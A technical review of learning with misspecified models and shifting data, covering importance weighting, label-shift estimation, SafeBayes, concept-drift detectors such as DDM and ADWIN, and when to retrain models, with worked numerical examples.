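With enough i.i.d. data, the average log-likelihood of $q$ approaches the left side. The first term on the right is the same for every $q$. In the limit, therefore, the member with the highest likelihood has the smallest divergence, as lecture notes from Stanford University point out. Maximum likelihood then finds the true distribution if the class contains it, and the closest wrong model otherwise.

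Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a class of only two models, in which a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Suppose the real frequency is 60%. The divergence is 0.15 bits for the 80% model and 0.55 bits for the 20% model, so each toss favours the 80% model by 0.4 bits on average. After 100 tosses, someone who starts with even odds and updates by Bayes' theorem will typically put the odds on the 80% model at about a trillion to one, and more tosses will make them more certain of it even though it is still wrong.

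The Bayesian version of the result came first. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a Bayesian gives the members of the class after seeing the data. Under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of members. That set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but it may contain several members when the model is incorrect, and the posterior then need not settle on one of them. For example, if a coin is fair, models that put the chance of heads at 20% and 80% are equally far from the truth, and the odds between them depend on whether heads or tails is ahead, and by how much. After 100 tosses the lead is typically about 10, which gives odds of about a million to one in favour of one of the two models, and further tosses can reverse those odds.

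In 1967 the Swiss statistician Peter Huber proved that maximum likelihood estimates converge even when the model class does not contain the true process. In *Maximum likelihood estimation of misspecified models* (1982), the econometrician Halbert White found that the limit may or may not be right about the quantity the user cares about. For example, a regression that assumes the wrong kind of noise can still get the slope right. But the standard significance tests become invalid, because they rely on the model's description of the noise. White also devised a check for misspecification that compares two formulas for the precision of the estimate. The formulas agree when the model is correct, so a clear disagreement is evidence of misspecification.

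The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later monograph, notes that some forms of misspecification prevent convergence even to the closest model.

Which member of the model family is "closest" also depends on the loss. A method that minimises another average loss approaches the member with the lowest expected value of that loss. If the loss is a smooth substitute for counting mistakes, that member may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

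### What more data removes

Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk that any rule could have, inside the class or outside it. The excess risk of a fitted rule $\hat h$ splits into two parts:

$$R(\hat h)-R^*=\underbrace{R(\hat h)-\min_{h\in H}R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\min_{h\in H}R(h)-R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

More data usually reduces estimation error, which comes from having a limited sample, but it does not change approximation error, which comes from the model class.

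In the cut-off example with inputs uniform on 0 to 1, the approximation error is the 20% that no single cut-off can avoid. A learner that puts its cut-off halfway between the examples on either side of 0.3 adds an estimation error of about $1/(2n)$ on average. Its expected risk is about 20.5% with 100 examples and 20.05% with 1,000. A learner with two cut-offs has no approximation error, but it has twice the estimation error because it must find two edges. Its expected risk is about 1% with 100 examples and 0.1% with 1,000.

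Here the larger class is clearly better, but with many inputs a larger class can need far more data. A lecture on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University compares linear regression with methods that average nearby examples. If the truth is linear, the excess risk of linear regression falls like $p/n$, where $p$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of examples. If it isn't, part of the excess risk never goes away. Averaging works for any reasonably smooth function, but its excess risk falls only like $n^{-4/(4+p)}$, and no method does better in the worst case. Halving that risk takes about 2.4 times as much data with one input and 67 million times as much with 100. The lecture calls this probably the best reason to still use linear models. It may be reasonable to keep a model known to be wrong when the flexible alternative would need more data than anyone could collect.

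### The best wrong model depends on where the inputs fall

Approximation error depends on the input distribution as well as the model class. For a single cut-off, it was zero while the inputs stayed below 0.8 and 20% once they spread to 1. The best model in the class can also change with that distribution. Suppose the true curve is $y=x^2$ and the model has to be a straight line. For inputs uniform on 0 to 1, the line with the smallest squared error is $x-\tfrac16$, which is never off by more than $\tfrac16$ there. For inputs uniform on 1 to 2, the best line is $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$. At $x=2$ the first line predicts 1.83 but the true value is 4, even though only the input distribution has changed (a pure covariate shift).

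Hidetoshi Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) supplied the standard remedy, which had precedents in survey sampling. Write $p_S$ and $p_T$ for the densities of the inputs in the source and the target. The learner wants the rule with the lowest risk on the target but has labelled examples only from the source. Because $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in both, the expected loss at any given $x$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]$, is also the same. Multiplying and dividing by $p_S$ then gives

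$$R_T(h)=\int p_T(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right]$$

The last expression is an average over the source distribution, so the learner can estimate target risk from source examples. This method, called importance weighting, gives each example the weight $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ and minimises the weighted training error.

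Now apply it to the cut-off example. The training inputs are uniform on 0 to 1. In the target, 90% of inputs lie between 0.7 and 1 and 10% lie below 0.7, uniformly within each part. The target density is then $0.9/0.3=3$ above 0.7 and $0.1/0.7=\tfrac17$ below it. Since the source density is 1 everywhere, these are also the weights. The two candidates that matter are the cut-off at 0.3 and a cut-off at 1, which amounts to "always 0". With 1,000 training examples that fall in their expected proportions, the comparison is:

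| | Cut-off at 0.3 | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Training mistakes | 200 | 500 |
| Training mistakes, weighted | 600 | 357 |
| Risk on the target | 60% | 36% |

Without weights, the learner picks the cut-off at 0.3, which is the best choice for the source but wrong on 60% of target cases. All its mistakes lie above 0.8, where the target has three times as many inputs. With weights, the learner switches to "always 0", the best that a single cut-off can do on this target. The error is still high, at 36%, because weighting finds the best member of the class for the new inputs but doesn't improve the class itself. Held-out examples need the same weights. In an unweighted test on the source, the cut-off at 0.3 would have an error of 20% and "always 0" an error of 50%, so the wrong rule would be chosen.

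### What the weights cost

A weighted sample carries less information than its size suggests, because a few examples dominate the average. If each term has variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$, while a plain average of $m$ terms has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

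In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,714, so 1,000 examples count as about 370. This is a rule of thumb, since losses in heavily weighted regions may vary more or less than losses elsewhere. If 99% of target inputs fall where only 1% of source inputs do, 1,000 examples count as only about 10.

For this reason the exact ratio is not always the best choice. Shimodaira showed that it is optimal for a misspecified model as the sample grows without limit, but for moderate samples the best weights lie between the ratio and no weighting. He proposed an information criterion for choosing the weights.

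The ratio is usually unknown, but the only target data needed to estimate it are unlabelled inputs. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends mixing equal numbers of source and target inputs and training a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's odds that an input came from the target are an estimate of that input's weight. In the example, three quarters of the mixed inputs above 0.7 come from the target, so the odds there are 3 to 1. Below 0.7, the odds are 1 to 7.

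The chapter also suggests capping the weights. In the example, a cap of 1 raises the effective sample size from about 370 to about 510. But it also biases the weighted average, which now estimates the two rules' errors at 50% and 39% instead of 60% and 36%, though the learner would still pick the right rule.

For label shift, the weights are ratios of class frequencies, $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. These too can be estimated from unlabelled data, if one knows how often a fixed test or classifier gives each output within each class. At the clinic whose patients had fewer fevers, fever occurs in 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy ones, and 10.8% of people now have it. If $\pi$ is the new share of infected people, then $0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.108$, which gives $\pi=1\%$. Infected people made up 10% of the old data, so each of them gets a weight of 0.1, and each healthy person gets 1.1. The calculation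 is valid only if the change is a label shift.

### Where the source has no inputs

Importance weighting can only reweight examples that exist. If the target stays the same as in the example above but the training inputs are again uniform on 0 to 0.8, the cut-off at 0.3 makes no errors anywhere in that range. Its weighted training error is therefore zero whatever the weights are, but its risk on the target is 60%.

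The true ratio averages 1 over the source when the source covers the whole target. Here it averages 0.4, because 60% of target inputs lie where the source has no inputs. This shortfall is the one warning sign, and the common practice of rescaling estimated weights to average 1 removes it.

The blood-test startup had much the same problem, since its sample contained few or no healthy older men to weight more heavily. *Environment and Distribution Shift* judged that conventional methods were unlikely to correct the startup's shift.

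### When the model is right

Weights were needed because, when the model class is wrong, the best model in it depends on the distribution of inputs. Tian (2024) briefly explains in *Lecture 3*, from a course at Columbia University, why this doesn't happen when the class contains the true $P(y\mid x)$. The true parameters then minimise the expected log loss at every $x$, so they minimise it under any distribution of inputs, whether source or target.

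Shimodaira had already shown that plain maximum likelihood is then the best of all the weighted versions, in the limit of unlimited data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every possible method. They proved that in the worst case nothing beats unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. Up to such factors, its excess risk on the target is

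$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target, which measure how sharply the expected log loss rises as the parameters move away from the truth. The inverse of $\mathcal I_S$ describes how uncertain the parameters remain after fitting on the source, and $\mathcal I_T$ describes how much that uncertainty raises the loss on the target. For linear regression with ten independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the source, the trace of $\mathcal I_S^{-1}\mathcal I_T$ is 10 if the target is the same. If the centre of the target moves 10 units away, the trace becomes 110. The shift makes the model less accurate on the target, but training on eleven times as many source examples makes up for it.

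Weighting does worse in this setting. Ge and colleagues show that their bound for the weighted method is never smaller than their bound for the plain method, and it also requires an upper limit on the weights. They also give cases where the model is misspecified and the ranking reverses, because the plain estimate converges to the wrong member of the class while the weighted estimate converges to the right one.

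Their theorem assumes that the source data carry information about every parameter, which rules out cases like two cut-offs trained only on inputs below 0.8.

Ge and colleagues argue that their result is increasingly relevant because very large models can express almost any relation and are therefore approximately well specified. This argument is only partly convincing because, although large models have small approximation error, the more parameters a model has, the less plausible it is that the source data determine all of them. Ge and colleagues also cite a result for kernel methods, which fit very rich classes of smooth functions, where unweighted fitting is provably suboptimal under covariate shift.

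### Weights in networks that fit everything

Importance weights make some training errors count more than others, which matters when a model can't avoid them all. A neural network that classifies every training example correctly makes no such errors, so Byrd and Lipton (2018) asked in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* whether the weights still have any effect.

They trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The class weights changed the predictions early in training, but the effect faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network labelled "dog" had no clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, which is no lower than the 78% agreement among networks that differed only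 in their random starting values. However, the 82% figure compares majority votes over nine networks each, which removes some of the randomness. The effect also faded in a language model trained to detect whether two sentences mean the same thing, but only after more than 100 passes, whereas people usually stop training such a model after three or four.

The explanation comes from earlier theory about linear models. Once a model separates the classes, it can always lower its loss further by making all its scores larger. With the usual loss, an example with a correct score of $m$ adds roughly $e^{-m}$ to the total. A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering that score by $\ln 256$, or about 5.5, which matters when scores are around 5 but hardly matters when they are in the hundreds. In the limit, the boundary runs as far as possible from the examples closest to it, so it depends only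 on where those examples are and not on how they are weighted.

The argument depends on the loss falling exponentially. If it fell like $1/m$ instead, doubling all the scores would halve every term, and the weights would keep their relative influence forever.

Some standard training practices restore part of the weights' effect. With L2 regularization, a penalty on large coefficients that keeps the scores from growing without limit, the weights continued to matter. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, has no such penalty and did not help. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not determine. They found the dependence on regularization troubling because nobody knows how strong a penalty produces the intended weighting. Discarding examples from one class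 did change the predictions, and they suggest it as an alternative when the training set is large enough.

They also considered the objection that weights should not matter for cats and dogs because a flexible enough network is a correct model, which makes weighting unnecessary. So they flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The classes were then no longer truly separable, but the network could still fit the sample perfectly, and the weights still had little effect.

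Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained these findings theoretically, covering both the course of training and performance on new cases. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the weights can still affect a network after a finite number of training steps. How much they affect the bound on its error depends on how they change the distance between the decision boundary and the examples, and on how well they balance the source and target data. Because training always stops after a finite number of steps, importance weighting can still be useful for networks, but a weight of 3 does not necessarily make an example count three times as much.

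### When Bayesian updating goes wrong

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gave general conditions under which the posterior concentrates on the members of a wrong model class that are closest to the truth. But Grünwald and van Ommen (*Bayesian Analysis*, 2017) showed that Bayesian inference with a wrong model can fail badly even in ordinary linear regression.

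In their main experiment there are 50 possible inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution, but only the first four matter. The true relation is

$$Y=0.1\,(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)+\text{noise}$$

The Bayesian averages over 51 models, with standard priors. The first model uses no inputs, the second uses the first input, the third uses the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere. In one version of the experiment this is true, and the variance is 1/40. In the other, a fair coin flip makes each example either an ordinary one with noise variance 1/20 or one in which all inputs and the outcome are exactly zero, so the average variance is again 1/40.

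The zero examples lie exactly on the true regression line, and the closest model in the class is still the one with the right four coefficients, which also makes the best predictions. Standard Bayesian averaging did very well in the first version, but in the second it gave most of its probability to models with far too many inputs. Its squared error was about three times the best possible until the sample reached roughly 100 examples, and it underestimated its own error. It eventually recovered, but much later when there were 100 possible inputs instead of 50. This suggests that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, though the experiments cannot prove it. Other common methods for choosing the number of inputs, including cross-validation, also had severe problems on the same data.

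This happens because a Bayesian predicts with a mixture of models, and a mixture can make predictions that none of its members can. Here the truth has no noise at zero and a lot elsewhere, which no single model allows. But complicated models that assume little noise all predict about the same value at zero and disagree everywhere else, so a mixture of many of them is narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, much like the truth. This mixture can have lower log loss than the best single model. The argument that bounded Solomonoff's total loss also applies here, and it guarantees that the mixture's total log loss will not be much worse than the closest model's. But it does not bound squared error, and the average of many overfitted curves can be a poor prediction.

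The repair, called SafeBayes, makes the updating slower. It raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} f(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{\eta}$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior probability of the model with parameters $\theta$, and $f$ is the probability density that this model gives to the outcome. With $\eta=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with $\eta=0$ the data have no influence at all. The difficulty is choosing $\eta$. The natural Bayesian way is to pick the value whose mixture best predicts each example from the ones before it. That fails, because it rewards the same deceptive mixtures and tends to pick values close to 1. SafeBayes also goes through the examples in order, but for each candidate $\eta$ it adds up a different loss:

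$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid\text{first }i-1\text{ examples})}\big[-\log f(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]$$

For each learning rate $\eta$, SafeBayes adds up the expected loss from drawing one model at random from the current posterior and predicting with it alone. It then uses the $\eta$ with the smallest total. A mixture of individually bad models has a high loss by this measure, even if the mixture itself predicts well. If the posterior has concentrated on models that make nearly the same predictions, this loss is almost equal to the mixture's loss, so it gives little reason to slow the updating down.

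In the experiment where half the examples were zeros, SafeBayes needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy as without them. No method could be expected to do much better, because the zeros carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in this experiment.

Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model design "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to learn whether similar failures occur in real data. The theoretical guarantee for SafeBayes is narrower than the experiments suggest. It assumes a limit on how much the probabilities that different models give to an outcome can differ, and it applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not the latest one. Someone who wants the lowest log loss should keep $\eta=1$, since ordinary Bayesian updating already does well by that standard.

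## Learning while the true rule changes: concept drift since 1986

The remedies for a wrong model class assume that the relation between input and label stays the same. In the cut-off example, suppose the lower edge of the true band moves from 0.3 to 0.5, while the inputs stay uniform on 0 to 0.8. The frozen cut-off at 0.3, which made no mistakes before, now mislabels every input between 0.3 and 0.5, or 25% of cases. The model class is still adequate, because a cut-off at 0.5 would make no mistakes. The learner has to detect the move and then stop relying on examples from before it.

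### From STAGGER to the adjustable window

*Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) gives the example of a fox whose prey has a white coat in winter and a brown one in summer. The fox can't tell from one failed prediction whether the cause is noise or a real change. The paper's program, STAGGER, counts how often each feature is present or absent in positive and negative examples, and uses the counts to set the odds of a positive label. A feature found in 30% of positive examples and 10% of negative ones triples the odds when it is present and multiplies them by 7/9 when it is absent. STAGGER also combines features, as in "small and red", and abandons a combination when its record gets worse.

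The test used blocks that differed in size, colour and shape. The positive blocks were first the small red ones, then those that were green or circular, then the medium and large ones. Accuracy fell after each change and then recovered, but the recovery took considerably longer when each phase had more than four times as many examples. Schlimmer and Granger thought the slower recovery was realistic, since animals also revise a well-practised habit slowly. It also happens because the program never discards its counts, so old examples still affect its predictions after the rule changes.

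The cut-off example shows how large that cost can be. Suppose a learner has 1,000 examples from before the move and $n$ from after it, and refits on all of them. A cut-off $c$ between 0.3 and 0.5 makes mistakes on old inputs below $c$ and on new inputs above it, so the expected number of training mistakes is

$$1000\cdot\frac{c-0.3}{0.8}+n\cdot\frac{0.5-c}{0.8}$$

This is a straight line in $c$, so its minimum is at one end. The best cut-off is 0.3 when $n$ is below 1,000 and 0.5 when $n$ is above 1,000. The refitted model therefore keeps its 25% error until the new examples outnumber the old ones. A learner that discarded the old data would have an expected error of about 0.5% after 100 new examples.

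Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, attributed drift to a hidden context, such as the season in weather prediction, that the learner can't observe. They built a family of programs called FLORA that learn only from a window of recent examples and adjust the window's length. If recent accuracy is below 70% and falling, or if the description of the positive examples has become too complicated for the number of examples it covers, FLORA treats this as a sign of drift and drops the oldest 20% of the window. Without such a sign, the window keeps its length or shrinks by one example at a time if the description is stable, and grows if it isn't.

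When the target switched among STAGGER's three concepts every 40 examples, FLORA's accuracy fell sharply after each switch but soon approached 100% again. A later version stored old descriptions in case a context returned. This helped when contexts recurred, but the program sometimes brought back the wrong description, and it did worse than the simpler version when the third concept first appeared. Widmer and Kubat set the thresholds by hand and thought it hopeless to make the rule completely general.

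### How much of the past to keep

Theorists asked how fast the true rule can change before no learner can track it. *Regret Minimization With Concept Drift*, by Crammer, Even-Dar and colleagues, credits David Helmbold and Philip Long with the first model of drift. Any such model must limit the change somehow. If the true rule switches at random between "always 1" and "always 0" after every example, past labels carry no information about the next one. Helmbold and Long therefore assumed that successive true rules disagree on at most a share $\Delta$ of inputs, and proved that a learner then needs only a fixed number of recent examples.

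The right number balances two errors, as Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, explain. A short window contains too few examples to find a good rule, and a long one contains examples from a source that has since changed. If the model class has VC dimension $d$, the window holds $m$ examples, and the source changes by at most $\Delta$ per example, then the error is roughly

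$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+\Delta m$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best window:

$$m^*=\left(\frac{d}{4\Delta^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

With $d=10$ and $\Delta=0.0001$, this is about 630 examples.

| Examples in the window | Error from too few examples | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 630 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 2,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
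| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

With 10,000 examples, the drift term alone reaches 1, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. The formula is a simplified upper bound that leaves out constant factors and assumes the source keeps moving away from where it was. An edge that moves back and forth would do less harm.

At the best window the total error is about $1.9\,(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, so the drift must be eight times slower to halve it. Without drift, estimation error vanishes as data accumulate, but under steady drift this error remains however long the stream runs. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a lower bound of the same order, so no method can improve on the cube-root rate in general. When the class always contains the true rule, the error can fall to the order of $(d\Delta)^{1/2}$, which is smaller for slow drift.

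The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows $\Delta$, but Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm does not need it. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example and repeatedly tests whether to double the window from $r$ examples to $2r$. For every rule in the class, it compares the error rate on the latest $r$ examples with the rate on the latest $2r$. If even the largest difference is no more than chance could produce, the older examples are safe to include and the algorithm doubles the window. Otherwise it stops. The resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, but comparing error rates for every rule in a class can take a great deal of computation.

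### Competing with a changing sequence of rules

Window theory still assumes that examples are drawn independently from a slowly changing source, but online learning theory drops that assumption. In each round the learner predicts a label and then learns the true one. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule, chosen in hindsight. Simple algorithms bring the average regret towards zero even if an adversary chooses every input and label.

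This guarantee is weak when the truth changes. Over 1,000 rounds with the edge at 0.3 and another 1,000 with it at 0.5, the best fixed cut-off makes about 250 mistakes. A sequence that switches once makes none. Crammer and colleagues therefore compare the learner's predictions $h_t(x_t)$ with those of the best sequence of rules $f_1,\dots,f_T$ that changes only slightly from round to round, apart from at most $K$ large jumps:

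$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(h_t(x_t),y_t)-\min_{f_1,\dots,f_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f_t(x_t),y_t)$$

An unrestricted adversary could still defeat any learner by placing each input next to the boundary and moving the boundary to a random side of it, so that no prediction is better than a random guess. Crammer and colleagues rule this out by requiring that any two consecutive rules disagree on at most a share $\lambda$ of the inputs in each round. The input distribution may change completely between rounds.

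Their general method restarts a standard algorithm every $m$ rounds. With $N$ rules to choose from, the algorithm's regret against the best fixed rule in a block is about $\sqrt{m\ln N}$. That fixed rule falls behind the changing sequence by at most about $\lambda m^2/2$, because after $t$ rounds the sequence has moved by at most $\lambda t$. Dividing by $m$ gives the average regret per round, if large jumps are rare:

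$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{m}}+\frac{\lambda m}{2}$$

This is the same trade-off as with the window, and the best $m$ gives an average regret of order $(\lambda\ln N)^{1/3}$. This average does not shrink to zero over time, because even a learner that fits the current rule exactly can't predict the next one. Low regret means only that the learner does nearly as well as the best sequence, which may still make many mistakes.

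For a single moving cut-off with noise-free labels, they give a simpler algorithm that tracks the interval where the cut-off could be. Suppose the cut-off must lie between 0.28 and 0.34 and moves by at most 0.001 per round. For the input 0.32, the algorithm predicts 1 because most of the interval lies below 0.32. If the label is 0, the cut-off must lie above 0.32, and after allowing for one more move the interval becomes 0.319 to 0.341. If a label is inconsistent with every cut-off in the interval, the cut-off must have jumped, so the algorithm starts again with the interval from 0 to 1.

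### Detecting drift from mistakes

Practitioners often prefer to leave a model alone until its mistakes give them a reason to replace it. A widely used method from 2004, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After $i$ examples it computes the error rate so far, $p_i$, and its standard deviation, $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It records the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point where $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. There are two thresholds:

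$$\text{warning: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}\qquad\text{drift: } p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

DDM starts storing examples at the warning level. At the drift level, the learner fits a new model on only the stored examples. If the error rate falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

If a model has made mistakes on 10% of 1,000 examples, $s_{\min}$ is about 0.95 percentage points, which puts the warning level at 11.9% and the drift level at 12.8%. If the true error rate then jumps to 30%, the warning comes after about 50 more examples and the alarm after about 100, so the new model starts with the 50 or so examples that arrived in between. If the jump came after 10,000 stable examples instead of 1,000, the alarm would take about 310 more examples, because the measured error rate averages the new mistakes over a longer record.

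Gama and colleagues tested DDM on artificial data where all the labels were reversed after 1,000 examples. A neural network trained without drift detection ended with an error of 49%, about what you would expect when the two halves of a dataset contradict each other. With detection, its error was 2%. A perceptron's error on the same data fell only from 12.6% to 11.5%.

They also used real data from an Australian electricity market, where the task was to predict whether the price in each half-hour would be above or below its recent average. A decision tree trained on all the data before the final day got 9 of that day's 48 half-hours wrong. It got 5 wrong when trained only on the latest 3,836 examples, which DDM selected. No other starting point they tried did better, even in hindsight. One day is a tiny test, but the tree also made fewer mistakes with DDM over the final week, 67 instead of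 79 out of 336.

ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent results, for example a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct prediction. It considers ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ results and a newer part with $n_1$. If the two averages differ by more than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

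for any split, it drops the oldest results and repeats the check. The constant $\delta$ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. With $\delta=0.002$, 1,000 results at 10% and then a jump to 30%, ADWIN needs about 225 new results, roughly twice as many as DDM. But after 10,000 stable results it still needs only about 215, because it compares the new results with the old ones instead of averaging them together. Small changes take far longer. A rise from 10% to 15% requires nearly 7,000 results on each side of the change, though a refined threshold that uses the variance needs fewer.

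A false alarm is harmful if it replaces a good model with one trained on very little data. In the window formula with $d=10$, going from 1,000 examples to 50 raises the first term from 0.10 to 0.45. DDM also relies on error falling while the source stays the same. For learners whose expected error rises with more data, it could signal a drift that never happened.

When they monitor mistakes, both methods need the true labels of recent cases. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and in the meantime neither method can detect a change in the relation between income and default.

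### What unlabelled data can reveal

Because labels arrive late, many monitoring systems compare new inputs with old ones instead. A common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the shares of old and new inputs that fall below the same value. If inputs that were spread evenly over 0–0.8 become spread evenly over 0–1, all the old inputs but only 80% of the new ones lie below 0.8, a gap of 0.2. With 200 inputs from each period, a gap above about 0.14 would occur only one time in twenty if the distribution had not changed, so the test would almost always detect this covariate shift.

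But moving the edge from 0.3 to 0.5, like swapping "cat" and "dog" overnight, leaves the inputs unchanged, so the test can't detect it. Monitoring a frozen model's outputs doesn't help either, because they depend only on the inputs. The model's cut-off at 0.3 labels 62.5% of cases as 1 in both periods.

Input monitoring also raises alarms about harmless changes. If all inputs moved to between 0.4 and 0.7 while the true edge stayed at 0.3, the test would signal a large shift, but the model would still make no mistakes. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the earlier and later halves of 590,000 payment transactions used for fraud detection. Of 428 features, 190 differed significantly, but performance did not consistently decline. With that many transactions, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

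An input monitor is more useful where the inputs and the true rule tend to change together, as they may with malicious software. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) groups successive batches of programs into clusters and refits a classifier only when the separation between clusters changes. This was about as accurate as refitting at every interval, and on average both methods were much more accurate than a model that was never updated.

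For label shift, unlabelled data can even supply the correction. The clinic in the fever example solved one equation to find the new share of infected people. With several classes, a classifier's confusion matrix provides one equation per class. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of class-$j$ cases that the classifier labels $i$, measured on held-out source data. Label shift leaves $C$ unchanged, so if $\pi$ lists the new class shares and $q$ the shares of each output in the new data, then

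$$q=C\pi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi=C^{-1}q$$

In 2018 Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola showed that this works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as the matrix has an inverse.

Suppose a classifier sorts patients into illnesses A, B and C, which were equally common in its training data. For each illness, it is right 80% of the time and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two. If a share $\pi_i$ of new patients have illness $i$, the share it labels $i$ is $q_i=0.1+0.7\pi_i$. So if it labels 31% of new patients A, 52% B and 17% C, then 30% have A, 60% have B and 10% have C.

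These estimates can be used to correct the model without refitting it. Dividing the new shares by the old ones gives weights of 0.9, 1.8 and 0.3 for diagnoses A, B and C. If the classifier gives a patient probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, multiplying them by the weights and rescaling gives about 21%, 62% and 17%, so the diagnosis changes from C to B. This correction requires the classifier's original probabilities to be well calibrated.

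A weak classifier makes the estimate unreliable. If the classifier were right only 40% of the time, the equation would be $q_i=0.3+0.1\pi_i$, and any sampling error in $q_i$ would be multiplied by 10 instead of 1.4. The equations can sometimes also show that the label shift assumption is false. If only 5% of new patients got the output C, the formula would give C an impossible share of −7%.

### Refitting on a schedule, on an alarm or not at all

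Drift detectors are hard to compare on real data because nobody knows exactly when the data drifted. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) addresses this by inserting known changes, such as swapped class labels or shuffled features, into seven real data streams. The detectors SEED, STEPD and ABCD consistently did best. Even when a detector finds a change, refitting the model may not be worth the resources it takes.

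*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) scores a retraining schedule by summing the error rates over all periods and adding a penalty $\alpha$ for each refit. If $\alpha=0.9$ and eight periods remain, one refit must lower the error rate by more than 11 percentage points on average to reduce the total. On data from the same Australian electricity market, the best schedule in hindsight had 5.6 refits on average when $\alpha$ was 0.1, and none when it was 0.9. The more sensitive of two ADWIN settings refitted about 1.2 times in both cases because its decisions did not depend on $\alpha$, which was too few refits for the lower value and too many for the higher.

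Their own method uses the records of earlier models to forecast how accurate the current model and its possible replacements will be. Across a range of refitting costs, it had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, which covered flight delays, an earlier cost-aware method was slightly better.

Dasari compared refitting policies under a different constraint, a fixed budget of 5, 10 or 20 refits. The model was linear, each label arrived immediately after the prediction, and a new model took effect only after a delay. The table gives average accuracy after the drift began. In the last row, the model also made a small update after every example.

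| Data | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | No refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| Network intrusions | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| Loan defaults | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |
| Artificial, with constant small updates | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |

When the model stayed frozen between refits, refitting on a fixed schedule worked best, except when two concepts kept alternating. In that case, error-triggered refitting had a small, statistically uncertain lead. When the model received constant small updates, full refits made practically no difference. Dasari concludes that teams should update incrementally if they can and otherwise refit on a schedule.

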